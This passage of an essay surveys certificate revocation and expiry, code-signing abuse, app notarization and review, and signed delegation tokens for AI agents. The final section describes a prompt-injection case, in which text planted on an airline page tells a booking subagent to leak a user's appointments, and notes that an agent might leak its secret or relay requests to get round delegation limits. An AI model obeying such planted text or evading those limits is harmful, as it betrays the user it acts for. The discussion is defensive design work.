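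Owners revoked more than 80,000 certificates in the first week, according to Mutton's *Certificate revocation* (2014), but that was a small part of what was needed. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues tracked certificates from the million most popular sites. Three weeks after the announcement, only about 10% of the affected certificates were still on servers with the bug, but owners had replaced just 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked fewer than 13%. When owners did replace a certificate because of Heartbleed, they left the old one unrevoked 60% of the time. In 4% of these replacements, they reused the old key, which made the new certificate pointless.

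Most owners fixed their software, so they evidently took the problem seriously. They may have neglected revocation because their sites looked fine without it and any harm would fall on visitors. Some also had to pay for it, since StartCom, an authority that gave away certificates, charged $24.90 to revoke one.

The number of sites revoking certificates dropped every weekend, though 95% of authorities had signed a new revocation list within the previous day. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people caused the delays, because either site owners hadn't requested revocation or authorities' staff hadn't processed the requests. Without revocation, some exposed certificates would have remained valid until 2020. These figures don't measure the harm, because nobody knows how many keys attackers stole.

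Browsers didn't reliably check for revocation either. Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system the following year. No mobile browser checked, and every desktop browser except Internet Explorer accepted a site's certificate when it couldn't get the revocation status. Because owners seldom revoked certificates and browsers seldom checked them, owners and browser makers could each reasonably say that their own effort was pointless.

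Dumitraș (2014), who co-wrote the Heartbleed study, judged the system "ill prepared for handling mass revocations". Two later incidents, both caused by certificate authorities' own errors, support this judgment.

### Three million certificates in five days

The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules for web certificates. An authority that improperly issues a certificate must revoke it within 24 hours or five days, depending on the error.

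On February 29, 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in how it checked CAA records, which list the authorities a domain's owner allows to issue certificates for it. If a request contained several names that needed a second check, the software checked one of them repeatedly. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) records that staff halted issuance within two minutes of confirming the bug and deployed a fix about two hours later.

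Let's Encrypt fixed the software in hours, but dealing with the certificates took three months. The bug affected 3,048,289 certificates, or 2.6% of those active. Only 445 of them, about one in 6,850, belonged to domains whose records forbade Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates. The rules still required it to revoke all 3 million by March 5.

Let's Encrypt asked for an exemption. Mozilla replied that it grants none, and that an authority has to decide for itself whether following the rule would do more harm than breaking it. By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 56% of the certificates and left 1,336,893 in place. Owners had already replaced nearly all of the revoked ones.

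*Incomplete revocation for CAA rechecking bug* (2020) explains why Let's Encrypt missed the revocation deadline. Most of the remaining certificates were still in use, and visitors who saw an error would look up how to get past it. The top search result for Firefox's error message told them to turn off revocation checking, and few would turn it on again. Revoking a million harmless certificates could therefore have weakened protection against dangerous ones. This is the false-alarm problem across the web, and Let's Encrypt was probably right to miss the deadline. All the affected certificates had expired or been revoked by May 29, which was possible only because none lasted longer than 90 days.

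### A day's notice at DigiCert

In July 2024, DigiCert, a large commercial certificate authority, had 24 hours to revoke 83,267 certificates, affecting 6,807 customers. One of its tests required customers to place a random value in their DNS records, and the rules required an underscore in front of it. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert: Random value in CNAME without underscore prefix*, reports that one part of DigiCert's system hadn't reliably added the underscore.

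DigiCert described the security risk as practically negligible, since a random value would almost never match a real name. A commenter on its report disagreed because some services let strangers create names under a shared domain but reserve those that start with an underscore. With the underscore missing, one of those strangers might have obtained a certificate for the whole domain. The commenter had the better argument, so the omission was a security problem, even if most of the certificates had gone to their rightful owners.

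DigiCert emailed its customers about 20 hours after it first reported the problem, and counted the 24 hours from then. According to *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322* (Rowley, 2024), many customers didn't see the notice in time, and some mistook it for phishing. Others ran hospitals' systems, telephone networks or cloud services and said they couldn't replace their certificates that quickly without cutting off service. Alegeus, a company in the health industry, persuaded a court to block the revocation of its certificates. It later settled for a seven-day postponement, according to heise's *DigiCert* (2024).

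Within an hour of the court order, DigiCert allowed itself up to five days. It meant to reserve the extra time for customers in exceptional circumstances, but a large number of customers claimed to qualify. Reviewing the claims overwhelmed the staff, who were also trying to help people replace certificates, so on August 1 DigiCert extended the deadline for everyone who hadn't finished. It had revoked all 83,267 certificates by the evening of August 3.

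Human review of exceptions failed here because the requests all arrived at once. If every customer had filed a claim and each claim had taken ten minutes to judge, the review would have taken about 1,130 hours. Finishing within a day would have required 47 people working 24 hours straight, and a team that size would have had almost nothing to do for the rest of the year.

DigiCert had reason to hurry. A month earlier, Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting another authority, Entrust, and *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that many of Entrust's failures involved late revocations. But pressure on DigiCert couldn't make its customers replace their certificates any faster.

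DigiCert mainly blamed the fact that most of the affected customers still replaced certificates by hand. Let's Encrypt's experience in 2020 supports this. Its subscribers relied heavily on automation and replaced twenty times as many certificates in less than 48 hours. But ordinary automation isn't enough, because a program that renews on a fixed schedule won't renew early in an emergency. After its own incident, Let's Encrypt began developing a way for an authority to tell customers' software to do so. This system, ACME Renewal Information, was available by 2024, but DigiCert hadn't yet adopted it.

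### Letting certificates expire

The industry has since come to rely less on revocation and more on expiry. A browser can read the expiry date from the certificate itself, so nobody has to remember to send a revocation message, and an attacker has none to block. If the owner does nothing, the certificate stops being valid, whereas under revocation it stays valid.

Let's Encrypt's *Replacing OCSP with CRLs* reports that the CA/Browser Forum made OCSP optional in August 2023. Let's Encrypt stopped putting OCSP addresses in its certificates on May 7, 2025, and shut down the service on August 6. It now publishes revocation information only in lists. In *The Slow Death of OCSP*, Ristić (2025) agreed with the decision because the protocol was "not making anyone more secure". Let's Encrypt also planned to start offering six-day certificates in 2025, according to SegmentFault's summary of the same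 newsletter.

For everyone else, the forum adopted a schedule in April 2025 that shortens the maximum lifetime in stages. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) reports that of the 30 certificate issuers that voted, 25 were in favor and none were against. The 200-day limit took effect on March 15, 2026. Some suppliers are moving faster. The University of Wisconsin's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025) tells staff that their supplier will cut lifetimes to 90 days on December 31, 2026.

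The benefit of a shorter lifetime is easy to calculate. Suppose a certificate lasts *L* days, someone steals its key at a random moment during that time, and nobody revokes it. The theft is equally likely to happen on any day, so the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L*. On average:

remaining validity = *L* ÷ 2

If the owner renews each certificate as it expires, then:

renewals per year = 365 ÷ *L*

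The dates below come from Helme's *Shorter Certificates Are Coming*.

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Mean validity left after a theft | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 0.9 |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 1.8 |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 3.7 |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days | 7.8 |
| Optional six-day certificate | 6 days | 3 days | 61 |

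Halving certificate lifetimes to reduce exposure doubles the number of renewals. An organization with 1,000 certificates that takes an hour to renew each one needs about 920 hours of work a year at 398 days, or half of one full-time job. At 47 days it needs nearly 7,800 hours, or about four full-time jobs, and at six days more than 60,000 hours. The schedule therefore makes manual renewal impractical for large organizations, which is part of its purpose. DigiCert told Mozilla's forum that it supported even 90-day certificates because they would force customers to automate.

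Expiry seems to work better than revocation has in practice. Certificates that last 398 days would match the average exposure of 47-day ones only if instant, fully effective revocation followed about 88% of thefts. Three weeks after Heartbleed, owners had revoked fewer than 13% of the vulnerable certificates.

The formula is somewhat optimistic. Programs usually renew certificates early to leave time to fix problems. If a program replaces a 90-day certificate after 60 days, a key stolen at a random point in those 60 days remains usable for another 60 days on average, not 45. Renewal also doesn't help if the new certificate uses the same key, and Zhang and colleagues found periods when up to 53% of replacements reused the key. An attacker who still has access to the server can also steal the next key.

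A 47-day lifetime won't remove the need for revocation either. If DigiCert made the same mistake in 2030, the average affected certificate would still have more than three weeks left, far longer than a 24-hour revocation deadline. Six-day certificates would expire much closer to that deadline, and the industry's rules don't require revocation information for certificates that last a week or less. The same reasoning supports short-lived tokens for agents. But such short lifetimes require constant renewal. If an authority went down for a week, every site using its six-day certificates would stop working.

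The schedule also limits how long an authority can rely on an earlier check. According to *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), an authority can reuse proof of domain control for 398 days under the old rules, but only for 10 days by March 2029. Domains change hands, so an old proof may describe a previous owner. Because software does the checking, repeating it for almost every renewal takes little effort.

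### Checking in public, after the fact

Expiry limits the damage from a wrongly issued certificate, but somebody still has to notice it. Any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any domain, so domain owners can't protect themselves just by choosing a careful authority. Certificate Transparency makes wrongly issued certificates easier to notice by publishing certificates in logs that anyone can search.

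Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a nearly final version to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to include it, and the authority delivers the promises with the finished certificate. Major browsers reject certificates without these promises. The logs are append-only. Each log regularly signs a short digest of all its entries, so outsiders can detect if the operator later removes or alters an entry.

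The logs list certificates without verifying that they are legitimate. Usually only the domain's owner knows whether anyone requested a certificate, and the owner can run a monitoring program that reports every new one for the domain. This spreads the work well, because each owner has to check only their own domain names, however many certificates the rest of the web uses. But an owner who never checks gets little protection. Shortening certificate lifetimes from 398 days to 47 will also produce more than eight times as many log entries, so the monitoring program will need a record of the owner's renewals to identify a false certificate.

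Checking certificates after they are issued is acceptable because a false certificate, unlike a deletion by an agent, does harm only if someone uses it, and the domain's owner can have it revoked.

Public records also let outsiders check on the authorities. When DigiCert published its list of affected certificates in 2024, a commenter looked up all 83,267 serial numbers in a public database and found all but 137. The certificates covered 172,047 domain names, a figure DigiCert had left out when it counted the affected customers and certificates.

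## Signed software: code signing, notarization and app review

Certificate authorities also vouch for the companies that publish software, but letting certificates expire gives much less protection here. A website can switch to a new certificate overnight, while a program already on millions of computers keeps its original signature and must keep working for years after the publisher's certificate expires. The software industry's solution to this problem makes revocation matter even more than it does on the web.

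### What a signature on a program proves

To sign a program, the publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs the hash. The program comes with the signature and the publisher's certificate. Windows recomputes the hash, checks the signature and certificate, and shows the publisher's name if the program asks for administrator rights. If the checks pass, someone with the publisher's key signed this exact file.

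Code signing doesn't show that a program is harmless. The certificate authority approves the publisher once and never sees the programs, so its work doesn't grow with the number of programs. But anyone who holds the publisher's key can then sign anything. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,089 pieces of malware signed with a single certificate from 2013, which its authority had never revoked.

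Some security software has skipped checks on files because they carried a signature. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (*Certified Malware*, 2017) made ten altered copies of five pieces of ransomware by attaching signatures taken from other files. A correct check would have rejected these signatures because they didn't match the files, but 34 antivirus products that had caught the originals missed at least one of the copies. Kim and colleagues think the products save time by using signatures to decide which files to scan.

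### Stolen keys and false names

Before issuing a code-signing certificate, an authority has to confirm that the applicant exists, often by checking government registers and company directories. The quality of those records varies by country, and criminals seem to take advantage of this. Zhao and colleagues found that Armenia and Vietnam were among the three most common countries for certificates issued to invented companies, but ranked only 85th and 48th among publishers of harmless programs.

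Kim and colleagues worked out how criminals had obtained 111 certificates. They started with antivirus reports from millions of computers and counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it. Of 153,853 signed files, 325 met that standard, and 189 of these had a signature that matched the file.

The researchers then looked at what else each certificate had signed. If a certificate had signed both legitimate programs and malware, someone had probably stolen a real publisher's key. If it had signed only malware, they searched business directories for the company it named. A match suggested that criminals had impersonated a real company, and no match suggested a shell company.

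| How criminals got the certificate | Certificates | Share revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Stole a publisher's key | 72 | 15.3% |
| Used a real company's identity | 22 | 40.9% |
| Used a shell company | 5 | 80.0% |

Nine other certificates remained unexplained. The last three belonged to developers whose infected computers had inserted malware into their programs before the developers signed them. That malware spread from 180 developers' machines to about 93,000 computers. Better identity checks wouldn't have helped, because the real publishers signed the malware themselves.

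The numbers are small, but the pattern in the last column makes sense. Revoking a real publisher's certificate can break products that people use, whereas no honest customers are harmed when a shell company loses its certificate. Real publishers also often don't know about the theft. Kim and colleagues wrote to 23 of them, and five of the eight that replied hadn't known that their certificates were on malware. One said that every developer at the company could use the machines that held the keys.

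Criminals who can't steal a signing key can buy a certificate. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) studied four leading sellers, who charged $350 to $1,000 for an ordinary certificate and $1,600 to $3,000 for one with extended validation.

Even extended validation doesn't stop criminals from getting certificates. Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026), a malware analysis written by Anthropic's Claude, describes a malicious file from November 2026 with an extended validation certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice. A company that publishes no software is a good target for impersonation because it has no reason to watch for programs in its name.

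In April 2026, an attacker got certificates from DigiCert without passing any identity check. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* reports that the attacker sent DigiCert's support staff malware disguised as a screenshot. From an infected computer, the attacker reached a portal where staff could view customers' accounts, including the codes for collecting certificates. A code and an approved order were enough to get a certificate, so the attacker collected ones that DigiCert had approved for real customers.

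DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 of which it linked to the attacker. Outsiders had reported 11 of them for signing malware. The first report came on April 5, according to VPN Central's *DigiCert breach exposed EV code signing certificates*, and DigiCert revoked the last certificate on April 17. The vetting had worked, but support staff had access to codes they didn't need. DigiCert has since hidden the codes from staff viewing a customer's account.

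### Timestamps and the revocation date

A timestamp lets a signature remain valid after its certificate expires. When a publisher signs a program, it can send the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. Years later, Windows can use the timestamp to confirm that the publisher signed the program while the certificate was still valid.

Malware authors can get timestamps too, because the timestamping authority sees only a hash. Their signatures also last indefinitely unless someone revokes the certificate. Revoking it doesn't necessarily invalidate everything it signed, because the certificate authority has to choose a date from which the revocation applies. A timestamped signature is valid if:

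issue date ≤ signing time < the earlier of the expiry date and the revocation date

Suppose a thief steals a publisher's key on March 1 and signs malware with it on March 10. The publisher, unaware of the theft, releases updates in April and May. Researchers find the malware on June 1, and the certificate authority then has to choose a revocation date.

| Revocation applies from | Malware signed March 10 | Honest updates from April and May |
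|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Still trusted | Still trusted |
| March 10 | No longer trusted | No longer trusted |
| The certificate's issue date | No longer trusted | No longer trusted, nor is any earlier release |

Revoking the certificate from March 10 looks like the best compromise, although any undiscovered malware signed in the first nine days of March would stay trusted. Only revoking it from its issue date is certain to cover everything the thief signed, but that would also do the most damage to the publisher's customers.

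The authority faced this choice with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment and became public in 2010. Its makers had signed part of it with a key belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company. According to Kim and colleagues, the authority set the revocation date to the day the malware was signed, which also invalidated the legitimate programs Realtek had signed after that day.

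Certificate authorities sometimes set a revocation date that is too late. In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) examined 891 certificates with revocation dates later than their issue dates. For 45 of them, the revocation date came after the certificate had been used to sign malware, and 250 pieces of malware remained valid as a result. (A summary table in the paper gives 62 certificates and 402 pieces of malware.) The largest error was 1,019 days.

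Zhao and colleagues found the same error in 322 of 1,354 revoked certificates, or 24%. The two rates aren't comparable because their sample included only certificates known to have signed malware. Nearly 70% of these revocations were backdated to the certificate's issue date or earlier, which means many authorities do accept the damage to legitimate programs.

If a criminal obtained the certificate by fraud and no honest publisher ever used it, the issue date is the right revocation date. DigiCert backdated its revocations this way after the April breach, according to a guide to the incident on the site Borecraft.

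Withdrawing trust too broadly can also do a lot of harm. In spring 2026, Microsoft's Defender antivirus program mistakenly flagged DigiCert's root certificates, which sit at the top of the chain for everything DigiCert issues. In *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026), DigiCert told customers to update Defender, which should restore any certificates it had removed.

### How late and how incomplete revocation is

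Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates in the 2017 study, and 109 of the 189 pieces of malware still had valid signatures. Kim and colleagues estimated that about 80% of such certificates would remain unrevoked more than five years after they were first used to sign malware.

*The Broken Shield* measured the delay more directly. A revocation list gives the date from which a revocation applies, which can be years before the authority published the revocation, so the researchers downloaded 215 lists every day for about five months in 2017 and recorded when each new entry appeared. For 254 certificates, they could compare that day with the day VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus products, first received malware signed with the certificate.

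In the study, authorities revoked certificates an average of 171 days after VirusTotal received the malware signed with them. The median was 38 days, so a minority of very slow cases accounts for much of the average. Industry rules gave an authority seven days to revoke a certificate after learning of the abuse. The delays don't show that authorities usually broke this rule, because an authority might not have heard about the malware until weeks after VirusTotal received it. But the study also leaves out certificates that nobody revoked, which makes revocation look more effective than it was.

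Often nobody had discovered the abuse at all. Kim and colleagues estimated how much was hidden with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If two independent searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ certificates and have *p* in common, then:

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *p*

For example, if one search finds 100 certificates, another finds 200, and 40 appear in both, the second search found 40% of the first search's certificates. If it also found 40% of all certificates, there are 500 in total, of which the two searches found 260.

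Using data from Symantec, then the largest security company, and from VirusTotal, researchers estimated that at least 1,004 to 1,786 unrevoked certificates had signed malware, depending on the week. That was 2.74 times the number found in the two sources combined. The true number was probably higher, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap between the sources and lowers the estimate.

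Revocation doesn't seem to have improved much since. Zhao and colleagues studied 11,797 certificates that had signed malware and found that certificate authorities had revoked 17.6% of them, compared with 24.3% in the 2017 study. The lower rate is weak evidence of a decline, because the new sample is a hundred times larger and comes from different sources. But the study is strong evidence that most abused certificates are never revoked. About 40% of the malware signed with these certificates still passed Microsoft's signature check, which includes a check for revocation.

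It may often be too late to revoke the certificate. An authority signs its revocation notices with a key that has its own certificate, and some rules require the authority to destroy the key once that certificate expires. After that, it may have no way to issue a notice that Windows will accept. Zhao and colleagues call certificates in this position "ghost certificates" and found that 3,789 of 9,725 unrevoked certificates (39%) met the conditions for being one. One major authority confirmed that it couldn't revoke a certificate for this reason. The number will keep growing, because every issuing certificate eventually expires while the signatures on timestamped malware remain valid.

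### Why shorter lifetimes help less here

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum lifetime of new code-signing certificates from 39 months to 460 days, starting March 1, 2026. Seven certificate issuers and Microsoft voted for it, and nobody voted against. If someone steals a key at a random moment, its certificate now has an average of 230 days left, down from nearly 600. The shorter lifetime limits only how long the thief can sign new malware, because anything already signed and timestamped stays valid.

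The limit will hardly affect criminals who get certificates under false names. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of the certificates these criminals used were already valid for only about a year. One-year certificates are cheaper, and a criminal who expects to lose the certificate has no reason to pay for a longer one.

Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes how a criminal business that the company calls Fox Tempest signed other criminals' malware through Artifact Signing, Microsoft's own signing service, using certificates valid for only 72 hours. Applicants have to pass an identity check, and Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities. The group created more than a thousand certificates and charged customers thousands of dollars. One customer distributed a fake Microsoft Teams installer that gave attackers access to victims' computers,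 which in some cases they used for ransomware.

The signed files circulated for much longer than three days. Microsoft lists one of the certificates as first seen on March 18, 2026 and last seen on May 11. But the certificates' three-day lifetime makes the revocation date easier to choose, because even revoking a certificate from its issue date invalidates at most three days of legitimate releases.

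Microsoft revoked over a thousand certificates, but its *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) says that the group kept creating fraudulent accounts, hundreds in all, and changed its methods as Microsoft closed the accounts. In May 2026, a year after the service began, Microsoft sued, seized the service's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. The group then tried to move its customers to another signing service. Other criminals are still getting three-day certificates. Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026) describes malware from November signed with one in the name of an audiovisual company. Microsoft has since revoked that certificate.

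Zhao and colleagues, whose data end in 2024, found unusually little abuse of Microsoft's certificates and suggested that the company's prevention was highly effective. Fox Tempest started in 2025, so the low rate may have meant only that criminals hadn't yet found a way to abuse them.

### Apple's automated scan

Apple checks the program as well as the publisher. Since 2020, Macs have by default blocked newly downloaded programs from outside the App Store unless Apple has notarized them. To get a program notarized, the developer signs it with a certificate from Apple and uploads it to Apple, whose software scans it for malicious content and signature faults. If the program passes, Apple issues a ticket, which the Mac checks for when the user first opens the program. Apple says the scan finishes within 15 minutes for 98% of submissions, and no person has to look at them.

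Each ticket covers one version of one program, which avoids much of the problem with revocation dates. If someone steals a developer's key, Apple can withdraw the tickets for the malicious versions without blocking the legitimate ones. Apple also has a record of what the thief submitted under the developer's name. An ordinary certificate authority has no such record, because publishers sign programs without telling it. Macs check regularly for withdrawn tickets, and Apple doesn't have to wait for another company to act.

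The scan can still miss malware, including variants of known malware. In August 2020, a student named Peter Dantini noticed a fake website distributing a notarized program posing as an Adobe Flash Player update. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher, identified it as Shlayer, then among the most common malware on Macs. Apple revoked the developer's certificate on August 28, the day Wardle reported it. Two days later, the same site was distributing new versions that Apple had also notarized, under a different developer's name.

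Quick withdrawal limits how many people a bad program reaches, but someone outside Apple had to notice this one first. The attackers could then start again with only another developer account and another 15-minute scan.

### App Store review

People also review apps submitted to the App Store. In 2024, Apple reviewed about 7.8 million submissions, including updates, and rejected about 1.9 million, or about one in four. Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours.

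Those numbers leave little time for each app. Apple has described its review team as more than 500 people. If 500 people worked 230 days a year, each would have to handle about 68 submissions a day, or one every seven minutes. A larger team would have more time, and automated checks do part of the work. Seven minutes is still about ten times the 45 seconds per request in the opening section's example.

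People can catch things that a scan for malicious code can't. A counterfeit banking app may contain only ordinary code that displays a form and sends what the user types to a server. It is harmful because it misrepresents who made it, and a reviewer can see this by comparing the app with its description and with the real bank. Apple says that in 2024 it rejected more than 320,000 submissions for copying other apps, being spam or misleading users. It doesn't say how many of these its automated checks would have caught without people.

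As with approval prompts, the rejection rate is a poor measure of how well reviewers detect danger, since Apple also rejects apps for crashing, being unfinished or breaking its business rules. Reviewers sometimes miss deception that a person should be able to recognize. In February 2024, the password manager LastPass warned its users about "LassPass", an app Apple had approved that imitated LastPass's name and logo.

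Some developers change an app after approval. In 2021, a man lost 17.1 bitcoin, then worth about $600,000, after typing his recovery phrase into an App Store app that posed as one from Trezor, a maker of devices for storing cryptocurrency. According to Apple, the developer had submitted the app as a tool for encrypting files and later turned it into a cryptocurrency wallet. An app can do this by loading new content from its own server without review, so more time per review would have made little difference.

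Submissions were growing even before coding agents came into wide use. Apple counted about 6.1 million in 2022, and the total rose by more than a quarter over the next two years.

### Keys used once and logged in public

A signing key is harder to steal if it exists for only a few minutes. Sigstore, an open-source project that began in 2021, lets developers sign software without keeping a long-term key. The developer's computer creates a new pair of keys, and the developer logs in through an existing account, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account for ten minutes. The computer then signs the file, records the signature in a public log and deletes the secret key.

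Anyone who later checks the file needs to confirm that the signature matches, that the log recorded it during those ten minutes, and that the account is the one they expected. The last check is essential, because anyone with an account can get a certificate. An automated build system can also sign under its own identity, so no person has to take part.

Because the key no longer exists, its certificate almost never needs to be revoked. The log also addresses the problem that Kim and colleagues found when they wrote to publishers. A developer can search it for signatures made under their name, much as a domain's owner can search the logs of web certificates. *The Broken Shield* had recommended a similar public record of every signed program, so that owners and authorities could tell when abuse of a certificate began.

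Criminals can still take over the account or the build system. In December 2024, attackers exploited a flaw in the automated build process of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, and released two versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Both had valid Sigstore signatures, which correctly identified the project's own build system as the source. The public record helped investigators work out how the attackers got in, but by then people had already installed the software.

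## Delegated authority for agents: scope, chains and revocation

The valid signatures on the malicious Ultralytics releases showed which build system had produced them. An agent acts for someone else, so a service that receives its request has to check who gave permission and for what, as well as where the request came from. If a person grants that permission once, in a form that software can check, the agent can make hundreds of requests without raising another approval prompt.

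### One flight booking, from user to subagent

Suppose Dana asks an AI assistant to book a flight to Denver on March 14 for under $500 that doesn't clash with her meetings. The assistant has to read her calendar and spend her money. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes authorizing the agent to buy from a booking service that already stores her card and can enforce the limit itself. If she pasted her card number into the instructions instead, only the model's reliability would keep the purchase within budget.

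The design extends OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, and uses three tokens. When Dana logs in, her identity provider issues an ID token that identifies her. The assistant has an agent-ID token, which can also describe what the agent is and what it can't do. Dana then signs a delegation token that authorizes this agent to act for her. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent. It also states the scope of her permission and gives either an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the permission has been revoked.

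The assistant may hand the purchase to a subagent that specializes in flights. In *AgentCap* (2026), a permission system for agents, the assistant would sign a child token for the subagent, and that token could only narrow the assistant's own scope. With invented limits, the booking might look like this:

| Holder | Token | Scope | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | ID token | Identifies her | Her login session |
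| Assistant | Agent-ID token, and a delegation token signed by Dana | Read her calendar for March 14; buy one flight that day for up to $500 | One day |
| Flight subagent | Child token signed by the assistant | Buy one flight that day for up to $450 | Five minutes |

The subagent sends its token to the booking service along with the tokens above it. The service then makes four checks:

1. Each token carries a valid signature, from the subagent's back to Dana's.
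2. Each token's scope fits inside its parent's.
3. No token in the chain has expired or been revoked.
4. The purchase falls within the scope of the subagent's token.

If *S*₁ is the scope that Dana granted and *Sₙ* is the scope of the last token, the service accepts a request *r* only when every token is still valid and:

*r* ∈ *Sₙ* ⊆ … ⊆ *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁

*AgentCap* repeats these checks for every request instead of relying on an earlier result. The checks require neither a person nor a model. Narrowing the scope also limits the damage from prompt injection. If an attacker plants text on an airline's page instructing the subagent to send Dana's appointments to a stranger, the subagent can't do it because it has no access to them.

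These checks compare each token with its parent but not with its siblings. If the assistant gives two subagents a $450 token each so that they can try different airlines, each token is narrower than Dana's grant, but the subagents could together spend $900 on two flights. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total across the tokens. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the amount against the overall limit before issuing a single-use credential.

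### Who answers for an agent

In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group), Bucci, Caballero and colleagues model online delegation on how people share things offline. They want it to be quick, partial, revocable and traceable to a responsible party. They also want people to be able to pass a permission on, combine permissions from different sources, and share across organizations that don't trust each other.

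Sharing a password is a poor way to delegate authority. The owner can't cut off a friend without changing the password, and the logs don't show whether the owner or the friend used it. In a proper chain, Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, and each can withdraw the permission they granted. If Dave misuses the permission, Alice holds Bob responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible, so Alice never needs to know who Dave is.

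In the draft, Bucci and colleagues are much less confident about the chain when Dave is an AI agent. An agent proves its identity with a secret, which a clever prompt might get it to reveal. The agent may exist for only a few seconds, and nobody can punish it. They compare an agent's identifier to the serial number of a car that has hit someone. The victim wants to know who was driving, and a malicious driver can always get another car. They conclude that an agent can never be the responsible party, though they also doubt it is fair to blame a person whose harmless instruction led to harm.

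These doubts weaken the case for the agent-ID token more than the case for the delegation token, which still links each request to a person. Under one proposal in the draft, an ordinary program would hold the secret keys, and the agent would have to ask that program to use them. This seems sensible, since a prompt can't extract a key from a model that never had it.

The draft also argues against forbidding agents to delegate. An agent that can't pass on a narrow permission may share its whole credential or relay the other agent's requests as its own, and the logs then record the wrong agent. *AgentCap* is stricter and restricts which types of agent may delegate to which and how long a chain may grow. Denying agents direct access to their credentials would prevent sharing but not relaying, so these restrictions are probably better at stopping mistakes than at stopping a determined agent.

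### Permission to make transfers, or to make this one

Ordinary OAuth grants authorize a whole category of actions. That is adequate for reading a user's calendar but much too broad for payments. If a user wants an agent to send Bob $100, the bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers. It doesn't learn what amount or recipient the user intended, or that the user wanted just one transfer.

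An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can include such details. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that each call would then need its own grant, which would bring back the stream of approval prompts. Some details also don't exist when the user gives permission. Their example is a user who wants to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Nobody can write the amount into a grant before Citi reports the balance.

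Their system, PAuth, treats the user's task as the permission:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and software sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a short program.
3. Ordinary software works out from the program which call that bank should expect. Chase should expect a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance, and only if the balance is over $1,000.
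4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies that it is $1,200 and signs the answer.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches Citi's answer. Chase checks the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, and calculates that a quarter of it is $300.

If the agent tries to send $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user about that specific transfer.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, shopping, travel and office work. They also made 634 calls that the tasks didn't authorize, such as paying the wrong person, using an unrelated tool or skipping a budget check. PAuth completed all 100 tasks without consulting the user. It stopped all 634 unauthorized calls and asked the user whether to allow them.

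The perfect score depended on careful wording. With the original wording, PAuth had to consult the user on 29 of the 100 tasks. One original task, for example, asked the agent to "check and update my rent payment" without giving the new amount, which the researchers' version specified as $1,200. An agent could fill in such gaps itself and show the user the revised text. But if an attacker has misled the agent, the revised text may contain the attacker's account number, and the only safeguard is the user noticing it.

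Catching all 634 calls is good evidence that the checking software works, but weaker evidence that it would stop real attackers, because the researchers designed the calls and an attacker would probably target the task text or the translation instead. PAuth also assumes that users carefully review every task before they sign it, and approval fatigue weakens that habit. Users would at least have less to review, because they would read the task once instead of answering a prompt for each call. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. A task is also closer to a plan than to a command, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands.

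Translation costs between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, and every service involved pays it separately. Each service also sees the whole task, so a bank might learn about a doctor's appointment that the user mentioned in the same instruction.

Payment companies have taken a similar approach. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission in a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of one transaction. OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol for agent checkout, and Visa has one that lets merchants verify an agent. A signed mandate needs protection against reuse, since an agent that presents two copies at once might otherwise pay twice.

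### Predicting what the user would allow

When a user's instructions leave something out, software could try to predict the user's answer instead of asking. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools, such as whether to give a passport number to a travel service. They could answer yes or no, and in either case choose whether the assistant should ask again next time.

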